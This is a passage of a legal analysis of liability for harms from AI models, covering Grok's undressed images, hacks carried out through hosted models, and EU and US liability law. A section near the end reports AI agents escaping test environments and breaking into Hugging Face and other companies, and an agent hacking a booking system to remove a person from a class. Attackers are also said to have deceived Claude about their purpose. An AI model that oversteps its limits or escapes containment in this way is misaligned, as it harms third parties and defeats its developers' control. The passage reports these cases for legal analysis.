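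### When the output is the injury

In the FSU and Tumbler Ridge cases, a jury would have to decide what the shooter would have done without ChatGPT. The Grok cases involve much less guesswork because the injury is the picture itself, which would not exist without Grok's output.

*Doe v. Boland* (2012) supports this view. An Ohio lawyer working as an expert witness had altered stock photos of two real girls into sexual images to show courts how hard such fakes were to detect. A federal appeals court upheld a $300,000 award against him, although he had used the pictures only in court. It held that creating and showing them was itself harmful to the girls. The award was $150,000 for each girl, a fixed amount that a federal statute lets child victims of certain crimes claim instead of proving their losses.

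xAI could reply that other "nudify" apps would have done the same job. That argument is weaker than OpenAI's point about public information. A fact about a gun is the same wherever the shooter finds it, but a picture from another app would be a different picture, and another company's responsibility. It also seems likely that many people who typed a request under a stranger's photo would never have gone looking for a special app.

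The superseding cause defence also fits badly, because it requires an act after the defendant's, and here the user's wrongdoing comes before Grok's post. The defence is stronger if a user makes an image privately and then sends it to the victim's classmates, but even then the danger of distribution is the obvious reason not to make the image.

The kind of injury is a bigger obstacle, because negligence claims over purely emotional harm are hard to win and strict product liability usually requires physical injury or property damage. A woman humiliated by a fake picture may have neither. This is probably why the plaintiffs added privacy and publicity claims, which treat the misuse of someone's image as a wrong in itself. Publicity claims usually require the defendant to have used the likeness for its own advantage, so it matters whether the plaintiffs can show that xAI profited from the feature.

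### Does Section 230 protect xAI?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most suits over what their users post. Congress passed it in 1996, after a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages because it moderated them. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. More than one party can therefore be responsible for the same content, and a company has no protection for content it helped create.

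xAI's case for protection starts with the user, who picks the victim, supplies or points to the photo, and types the instruction. On this view Grok is a neutral tool, like a photo editor, and everything unlawful about the picture comes from the person using it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in California, held that a flatmate-finding site was immune for what users wrote in an open comments box. Grok's prompt box is just as open. Automation doesn't necessarily remove the protection either. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's software had cut up a web page so that a search result seemed to link a man to a child indecency case. Another appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google.

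But Google's software only rearranged other people's words. Grok starts with a photo of a clothed woman and generates what the photo doesn't show, and the generated part injures her. *Roommates.com* also held that a site loses immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, as that site did by making users answer discriminatory questions. Producing the offending part of a picture seems a larger contribution than asking a question. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content falls outside Section 230 because generating it goes beyond choosing or organising other people's content. His remark isn't binding, but it agrees with the natural reading of the statute.

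The plaintiffs have a second argument based on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a Ninth Circuit case about the same Speed Filter that figured in the Georgia crash. The court let parents of boys who had died in a speeding car sue Snap because their claim concerned the filter's design, not anything a user had posted. The Grok plaintiffs can similarly object to the design of a photo editor released without a block on undressing people. xAI would answer that the filter's danger was fast driving, whereas all the harm here comes from content, but that distinction helps xAI only if the content counts as someone else's.

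Liability for spreading the images is a harder question, because X has a much stronger claim to Section 230 protection than xAI does. When an ordinary user reposts a picture, the repost is that user's content, and Section 230 probably covers X's failure to remove it. X could also argue that Grok's posts come from "another" provider, since X Corp. and xAI are legally separate companies. A judge might find that unconvincing because one group owns both companies and built the chatbot into the network. The plaintiffs in the first two class actions avoided some of this dispute by suing only the xAI companies, while Baltimore sued X as well.

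Courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that a platform's recommendations are its own speech and get no immunity. The Ninth Circuit has been more protective of platforms, which helps X in California. The two circuits also disagree about Section 230's exception for intellectual property law. The Third Circuit includes state publicity rights in the exception, while the Ninth Circuit limits it to federal law.

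None of the reported rulings in the Grok cases settles these questions. xAI looks likely to lose on images that Grok generated and posted, and X looks likely to win on many of the reposts. The plaintiffs could then hold xAI liable for the original injury but might recover less for the spread of the images.

### What SpaceX told investors

Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX had to file a Form S-1, the registration statement that contains a company's prospectus. It published the first version on May 20, 2026, followed by *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on June 1 and another amendment two days later. The shares began trading on June 12, and the offering raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

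In the June 1 version, SpaceX warns that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", and could attract regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits. It says regulators and law enforcement authorities in the US and abroad are investigating allegations about explicit images made without consent and sexualised images of children. The company also says that it already faces proposed class actions, and that regulatory sanctions could include "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past".

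Another risk factor covers Grok's outputs more generally. SpaceX says that third parties have used AI for improper purposes, and that it may lack "insight into, or control over," what they do. That description fits an outside app that licenses the model, but it fits Grok on X poorly, because there xAI ran the model on its own servers and Grok published the results.

In the notes to its accounts, SpaceX named the first two class actions and the Baltimore suit, gave the court and date for each, listed the main claims, and said the defendants would fight them "vigorously". At the end of 2025, it had an accrual of $530 million (money set aside for losses it considers probable and can estimate) for litigation across the whole company. For everything else, it said it could not estimate the possible loss or a range. It also warned that losses in some of the listed matters were reasonably possible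 and might be material, but did not say which.

*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, a WIRED article, said the $530 million accrual was partly for complaints about sexualised images, and Moneywise made a similar link. The filing doesn't make that connection or give an identifiable amount for Grok's images, and the dates make the link doubtful. The accrual is from December 31, two days after the feature launched and more than three weeks before the first class action. The same note describes likelier candidates, including a €120 million European fine on X and a $105 million patent verdict with $67 million in interest, though SpaceX was contesting both. By August the accrual had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026), even though the Grok cases were still going.

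SpaceX told investors that "we do not maintain as much insurance coverage as many other companies do", and that in some cases it has none. It did not say whether any policy covers claims over Grok's outputs. An investor should probably assume that SpaceX would pay most of a large judgment itself.

SpaceX says it relies on Section 230 to protect activities including "linking, caching, ranking, recommending and hosting", a list that doesn't mention generating content. The passage is in a risk factor about intellectual property, and SpaceX doesn't tell investors there that the protection may not cover what Grok generates.

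### What the public already knew

SpaceX's prospectus gives no count of images or victims in its risk factors on Grok or its litigation notes, although the Times and CCDH estimates had been public for four months. It mentions the loss of markets but does not name a country or the revenue involved. The risk factor names two inquiries, one by Ireland's data protection regulator and a broader one by the US Federal Trade Commission into companion chatbots. By then, California's attorney general, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission had all announced investigations into Grok's images.

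In April, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported on a draft of the filing for Reuters and also quoted Musk's earlier remark that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children doesn't directly contradict him, because an image can be sexualised without being naked. But an investor assessing the children's class action would have wanted to know which description was closer to the truth. SpaceX was best placed to find out, since it had the images and CCDH had only a sample.

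In its litigation notes, SpaceX gives investors figures for a Dutch privacy suit without predicting a verdict. It reports that the plaintiffs claim to represent 11 million people and want €250 to €2,500 for each, a total of €2.75 billion to €27.5 billion. It also reports that the court had declined to let the case proceed as a class action. For the Grok suits, SpaceX lists the kinds of damages sought but gives no number of people or sum per person. It says the children's suit includes "certain federal statutory claims". If those include claims under the statute from *Boland*, damages would total $150 million for every thousand children who won.

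There are plausible reasons for the omission, but they only justify giving a wide range or explaining the uncertainty. In January the plaintiffs themselves may not have known how many people they represented, and a count of images in the prospectus would have become evidence against xAI in every one of these cases. A count also isn't an estimate of loss, because consent, Section 230 and class certification could each remove most of the claims. None of these reasons applies to revenue that SpaceX had already lost in countries that blocked Grok.

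## Computer crime carried out through hosted models

A company that hackers have robbed often knows only that somebody copied its files, and may never learn that an AI model carried out most of the theft. By contrast, a woman whose photo Grok altered on X could see which model had done it, because Grok posted the picture under its own name. The company's losses are also mostly financial, which makes a tort claim harder to win.

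### Three cases that Anthropic disclosed

Much of the public evidence about hacking with hosted models comes from their developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. Ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic gave no total for what victims paid. The company banned the accounts, built an automated screening tool to catch similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

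In the second case, an espionage campaign, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and later attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work.

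Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One attack on a software provider gave the thieves data from about 200 of its business customers, and an attack on another provider reached thousands. Anthropic detected and banned the accounts, and contacted authorities and victims. The report also describes another criminal who took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million.

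A ransom demand is a poor measure of loss, because the victim may refuse to pay and will need investigators and lawyers either way. Anthropic also says it chose the 2026 cases because they were notable, not typical. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives a better idea of the number of cases. It reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. But one criminal can hold several accounts, and some of the banned users may not have harmed anyone.

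### Nobody appears to have sued the developer

As of early December 2026, no victim of a hack that criminals carried out through a hosted model appears to have sued the model's developer.

After a data theft, people usually sue the company that held the data. In April 2026, for example, a New York man brought a proposed class action against an AI hiring startup over data stolen in an attack on its supply chain (Mealey's, *AI Hiring Startup Hit With Data Breach Class Suit*, 2026). OpenAI has also faced such a suit, as a company that allegedly failed to protect its users' information (Legal Tech News, *OpenAI, Mixpanel Hit With Novel Data Breach Class Action Over November Cyberattack*, 2025).

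Even a victim who knows which model was involved may blame only the person who used it. Dorsia, a hospitality platform, alleged in November 2026 that a former engineer had used a company-paid Claude account to plan his move to a rival, and had ignored the chatbot's warning that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* mentions no claim against Anthropic.

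The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence about whether they would succeed, since the incidents are recent and many companies prefer not to publicise a breach. Cyber insurers may be more willing to sue. An insurer that has paid a victim's claim can often sue whoever caused the loss, and it would not be publicising a breach of its own.

### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, a plaintiff generally can't recover in tort for purely financial harm. The rule is best known from product cases. If a factory loses a week's output because a machine breaks down, the owner has to rely on its contract with the seller.

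Courts apply a similar rule to negligence claims between strangers. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out for months and local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the Supreme Court of California held that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence because they had suffered no injury or property damage. The court saw no sensible way to limit such claims if it allowed them.

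A hacked company that sues a developer seems to be in much the same position as those businesses. California makes an exception where the defendant's work was meant to affect the plaintiff specifically, as when a contractor is slow to renovate a tenant's restaurant. A developer has no such connection with a stranger its customer attacks. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue over purely financial losses from a data breach, but the defendant was the employer that had collected and stored their data.

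Whether an attack damages property depends partly on what the attacker did. The extortionist in the August 2025 case copied files, so the victims still had them. Wiping a company's servers is closer to ordinary property damage, though some courts don't regard data as tangible property.

The rule doesn't help a defendant when somebody gets hurt. In Alabama, a mother sued the hospital where she had given birth during a 2019 ransomware attack. She alleged that staff missed signs of the baby's distress because monitoring systems were down, and that the baby later died of the resulting brain injury. If attackers had used a hosted model, a family like hers could also sue the developer. That suit would probably be much more dangerous to the developer than one over a stolen customer list.

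Legislatures can also create claims for financial harm. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets hacking victims sue for what an attack cost them. But it doesn't allow suits for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, which is close to what a victim would allege about a hosted model. The exclusion applies only to claims under the Act, so it wouldn't defeat a negligence claim under state law.

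### Proving which model the attacker used

A victim's logs may record an intruder's commands but usually don't show which model wrote them. The model's developer has better records, but Anthropic points out that it can see only how people use Claude, and some of the attackers it describes used several models.

Business customers connect to a hosted model with an API key, which works like a password for software. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Activity on a stolen key looks as if it comes from the key's owner, so the retailer would have trouble showing that Anthropic should have spotted the thieves sooner. Another group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, so a hacker who had bought that access could name the wrong developer even in a full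 confession.

A victim can sue an unknown hacker as "John Doe" and subpoena the developers whose models the hacker may have used, but those developers may not have the relevant records. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a system for businesses that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. This is good for customers' privacy, but it may leave a victim with little to subpoena, depending on what the monitoring tools save.

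A victim finds out most easily when the developer notifies it, as Anthropic says it did in the espionage and ShinyHunters cases. If victims start suing, developers will have a financial reason to send fewer of these notices.

### The criminal's act and the victim's security

A developer that called the hacker's crime a superseding cause would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. Anthropic had publicly described several similar operations by the end of 2025, and its 2026 prospectus warns of "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

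The defence looks stronger for the 2025 espionage campaign, which might fit the narrow exception that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* makes for sophisticated jailbreaks. The spies deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for, and Anthropic called the campaign highly sophisticated. But in September 2026 Anthropic wrote that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", and a plaintiff would quote this against the defence.

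Anthropic's reports also contain evidence for both sides on whether the attacks would have happened anyway. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that one ransomware seller could not have built the software's core components without Claude's help. A victim of that ransomware would have an unusually good case on factual cause. In 2026 the company wrote that the attacks it had seen used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and that none depended on an entirely novel technique. A developer could use this to argue that a competent criminal would have got in without AI. The victim could reply that competent criminals had previously left it alone, since Anthropic also says AI has made marginal targets worth attacking.

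An attacker's use of familiar methods also suggests that the victim could have protected itself. In California, a plaintiff's own carelessness reduces its damages in proportion. A company that lost $1 million and was 60% to blame, perhaps for ignoring a security update for a year, could recover at most $400,000. It would recover nothing in most states, which bar plaintiffs who are more than half at fault.

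The people whose records the company held aren't to blame for its poor security. They would probably sue the company, which might then try to make the developer share the cost. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* quotes an expert who compares this to a shop that pays for selling a faulty product and then seeks money from the manufacturer.

### How contracts move the cost

Many of the businesses affected by a hack have contracts with one another, and those contracts may determine who pays before anyone turns to tort law. A liability cap in such a contract limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year.

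Suppose a software firm uses a hosted model in an app that stores records for 200 client companies. A criminal manipulates the app into releasing the records, and each client spends $50,000 dealing with the breach, or $10 million in total. The firm's contracts cap its liability at $20,000 per client, so it owes the clients $4 million. It then claims against the model's developer, whose liability is capped at a year's fees of $300,000. If both claims succeed and both caps hold, the clients bear $6 million of the loss, the firm $3.7 million and the developer $300,000.

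The clients never agreed to the developer's cap, so in principle they could sue the developer for the remaining $6 million. But they have lost only money, so the economic loss rule would probably bar their claim. The developer therefore has some protection from its customer under the contract and from everyone else under tort law.

An indemnity from the software firm, like the one in the brake case, could reduce the developer's share further. Developers also indemnify their customers, but the best-known indemnities cover copyright claims over a model's output, not hacking. Some contracts make customers responsible for everything that happens on their accounts. Read literally, such a term could make a company pay for attacks on strangers carried out with its stolen API key.

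Courts don't always enforce contractual caps on liability. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the Supreme Court of California held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. A cap may also fail if the defendant was grossly negligent. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited any liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta go ahead with claims for gross negligence and computer trespass.

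### When the developer's own test does the hacking

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and, without a request from any customer, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking. LASST says agents had reached the internet by May 26 and took control of an internal software tool a month later. OpenAI allegedly took the compromised tool offline on July 5 and restarted the tests on July 7. About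 700 agents took part in the attack, which began on July 10.

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". But it can't blame a criminal customer, and nobody needs to work out whose model was responsible, because OpenAI has published a technical report on the incident. If LASST's dates are right, OpenAI also had a clear chance to prevent the attack by leaving the tests switched off. It could still argue that it didn't foresee what the agents would do next. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after the threat had been contained. That supports a claim that OpenAI didn't know about the attack, but it is poor evidence of careful supervision.

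Intent is a bigger problem for plaintiffs. The CFAA requires it, but law firms cited by the Independent Tribune say no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program breaks in without a human's direction. LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system or causes access to it without permission. A judge would have to decide whether a company that knew its agents were escaping also knew that they would enter other people's computers.

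OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires plaintiffs to have been injured themselves, and says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the breach. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar diversion of staff time as enough to sue. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide for damages, and LASST mainly wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue.

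California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over hacking by AI agents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Bonta also accuses the company of withholding information from his investigation.

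Other developers have had similar incidents. *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its own incidents after reviewing its models in response to the Hugging Face attack. Meta attributed one incident to Irregular, an outside firm that was evaluating its model and had accidentally given it internet access. A company hacked in such a test could sue both the developer and the evaluator, but it would still have to deal with the economic loss rule and any weaknesses in its own security. The contract between the developer and the evaluator might determine how they split any damages.

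Some cases fall between customer misuse and a test gone wrong. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. Unless the user knew how the agent would get him a place, the developer could hardly argue that he had committed a crime that broke the chain of causation.

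## Laws that place or remove liability

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product or when a user's crime frees the chatbot's maker from liability, but legislatures can decide both questions by statute. The European Union has decided them largely in favour of victims, and a bill in the US Congress would do so in part. In 2005 Congress favoured the gun industry over victims, and in 2026 an Illinois senator proposed a law to protect AI developers from claims over the largest disasters.

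### The EU directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive replaces one from 1985 and expressly lists software as a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, software counts whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is a service would therefore give it little protection in a European product liability case.

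A developer can still make a weaker version of the argument about expression, because the recitals exclude "information" from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The developer in the brake case could say that its model's answer was also information. The injured man would reply that his complaint is about software without a working filter, and that the recital covers the content of things like e-books, not programs that compose answers.

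A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. That includes some misuse, but the examples in the recitals are an inattentive machine operator and a child. Another recital, which explains when courts should presume a defect, limits foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The developer's best argument is probably that sabotage falls outside this limit because it is unlawful, even though it may be predictable. An app that is safe for honest customers might then not be defective.

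However, recitals guide interpretation but lack the force of the articles, and foreseeable use is only one of the circumstances a court considers. According to the recitals, a product can also be defective because of a cybersecurity vulnerability, which mostly matters when a criminal exploits it. A filter that a jailbreak easily defeats closely resembles such a vulnerability. It would be odd to hold a developer liable for a weak filter but not for having none, so a court might well find both products unsafe.

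Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission, such as a user's crime, cannot reduce the maker's liability when a defect also caused the damage. The victim's own carelessness still can. In California, the developer could admit that its model was unsafe and still argue that the sabotage was a superseding cause, but in Europe it would have to rely mainly on showing that the model wasn't defective.

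The directive also lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to proportionality and protection for trade secrets. This matters more in Europe than it would in the United States, where each side can already demand many of the other's internal documents. The law firm Reed Smith warns in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that many member states don't treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. A company might therefore have to hand over its in-house lawyer's memo about a weak filter.

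The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence that it must disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. It presumes causation if the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and claimants need not explain how an AI system works. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

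The rule on complexity would seem less generous to an American than to a European. European courts often demand a high degree of probability, so accepting "likely" brings them closer to the American standard of "more likely than not". A claim like Joshi's over the FSU shooting could fail on either continent if it depended on three steps with a combined chance of 42%.

Suppose the brake case happened in Germany, with an app and a model released after the new rules took effect. The injured man could sue the software firm as the app's manufacturer and the developer as the manufacturer of a component, and collect the whole sum from either. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or the firm's instructions, for example because the firm had told the model to answer every question about brakes. The developer couldn't use a contract or a national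 cap to limit what it owed him, because Article 15 forbids both.

Hosting a model increases the developer's liability risk here as well, because a product stays within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. The manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise during that time, including the lack of a necessary safety update. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, but a developer would struggle to use it for a missing filter after years of published research on jailbreaks.

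### Whom the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Companies can't claim for their own losses, although an insurer that has paid an injured person may be able to take over that person's claim. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves.

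The man with the broken back is therefore covered, but the businesses that ShinyHunters affiliates robbed are not. People whose records were only leaked are not covered either, because the recitals distinguish a leak from the destruction of data. A woman whom Grok undressed in an image would need a diagnosis of psychological harm, since humiliation alone would not be enough. All of them may have claims under other laws, including data protection law.

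In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development too. That would address incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test.

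Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many look likely to miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany has since brought the total to at least four, with a law that its parliament passed on October 8 and the official gazette published on October 27, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4. The Netherlands and Slovakia were well advanced in Reed Smith's count and may have finished since, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

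If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The victim could ask a judge to interpret the country's existing law in line with the directive, or sue the state for being late.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. The old rules still govern earlier models, though a substantial update can turn an old model into a new product. Developers revise hosted models often, so lawyers will probably argue about which updates were substantial.

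### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty. It would also impose strict liability for an AI system that is defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Victims, including bystanders, could sue even if they had bought nothing from the developer.

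The bill covers more kinds of harm than the EU directive does, including financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. That would help the women in the Grok cases. A hacked company, however, might not be able to sue. Financial injury counts as harm, and the definition of a claimant includes corporations, but the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The sponsors may not have intended to exclude companies, since the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

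The bill would establish that a hosted model is a product, and its wording on foreseeable misuse would support the man in the brake case. But it has no equivalent of Article 13. He would still have to show that the defect was a proximate cause of the crash, and the bill doesn't say when a crime breaks that link, so the developer could still argue that the sabotage was a superseding cause. To claim careless design, he would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design was available, unless the developer's design was manifestly unreasonable.

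The software firm might drop out of the suit. The bill calls a business that uses or operates an AI system a "deployer", and a court must dismiss a deployer on request if the developer is in the case and able to pay. A deployer loses this protection if it substantially modified the model in a way the developer neither authorised nor expected, or deliberately misused it. The developer would argue that the repair app is itself an AI system, which would make the firm a developer too. Read literally, the bill also makes the saboteur a deployer, because the term includes people who use an AI system for themselves.

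The bill would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability under it, which might include terms that cap liability at one year's fees. It would apply to suits filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that this could raise due process and fairness concerns. The bill would leave the First Amendment defence largely intact. Its sponsors wrote that their framework does not implicate expressive speech, but courts will decide whether that is true.

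Durbin argued that letting victims sue would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Hawley could then reintroduce it, but without Durbin, who is retiring.

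### The gun industry's shield

Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) in 2005 in response to a spate of lawsuits that sought to hold gun companies liable in tort (Obermeier, Faucette and Nolette, 2025, *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit*). The Act bars most suits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. It applies in both state and federal courts, so it overrides state tort law.

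Three of its exceptions matter for a comparison with AI:

- A seller can be liable for negligent entrustment. This exception let the Missouri mother who had begged a shop not to sell her daughter a gun keep that claim, though the state's supreme court held that the Act barred her ordinary negligence claim.
- A maker can be liable for a defect that causes injury in foreseeable use. But if someone fires the gun deliberately while committing a crime, the Act treats the crime as the only proximate cause.
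- A company can be liable if it knowingly broke a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, in the words quoted by Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm.

The exception for sales and marketing laws let the families of nine Sandy Hook victims sue Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand. In December 2012 a 20-year-old man killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. The families argued that selling such a rifle to civilians was negligent entrustment, and that Remington's advertisements encouraged buyers to use it for illegal attacks.

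In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected the entrustment claim but allowed the advertising claim by four votes to three. It held that the state's general ban on unfair trade practices counted as a statute applicable to marketing, although the ban doesn't mention guns. Remington's insurers settled in 2022 for $73 million, so no jury decided whether the advertisements had influenced the killer, who had not bought the rifle himself.

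Mexico tried to use the same exception when it sued seven gun makers and a distributor, alleging that they had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. The US Supreme Court ruled against Mexico 9–0 on June 5, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Elena Kagan, relying on *Taamneh*, wrote that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting. Mexico said the makers knew that some dealers broke the law and supplied them anyway, but it did not identify any particular illegal sale that the makers had helped with.

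The decision left the exception in place. According to a Federalist Society summary, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that Mexico's claim failed because it did not identify any statutory violation, and that Congress wanted legislatures rather than courts to control gun policy. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that a plaintiff might first need a ruling in another case that the company had broken the law. If the Court adopted that view, a suit like the one against Remington would be much harder to bring. New York and several other states have passed laws on how gun companies do business, written partly to fit the exception.

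If Congress gave AI models the same protection, the man in the brake case would probably recover nothing from the developer. His defect claim would fail because the sabotage would count as the only cause of his injury. A negligent entrustment claim might work if the developer already knew that this user was dangerous. He could also sue under a consumer protection law if the developer advertised safeguards that it knew didn't work. But he would have to connect the advertising to the crash, which would be hard because a saboteur is unlikely to choose an app for its safety. States would probably have an easier time. PLCAA bars suits over criminal misuse, but Florida and the eight states that sued OpenAI in October mostly object to what it told consumers.

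### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill would protect developers of frontier models, the most advanced and expensive ones, from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage.

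A developer would get this protection only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could also satisfy the publication requirement by agreeing to follow certain safety requirements in the EU's AI Act or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Following those EU requirements would not give a developer immunity under the EU's product liability directive, but agreeing to follow them could help protect it from a lawsuit in Illinois.

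The bill would not affect the claim in the brake case, because one broken back is far below the threshold. The injured man could still sue for ordinary negligence. Suppose instead that a carelessly designed model helped a user make a chemical weapon, and that each serious injury would normally lead to $5 million in damages. The developer could owe $495 million if 99 people were injured, but nothing if 100 were injured and it met the conditions. Because of this threshold, its lawyers might try to prove that the attack was worse than the victims claimed.

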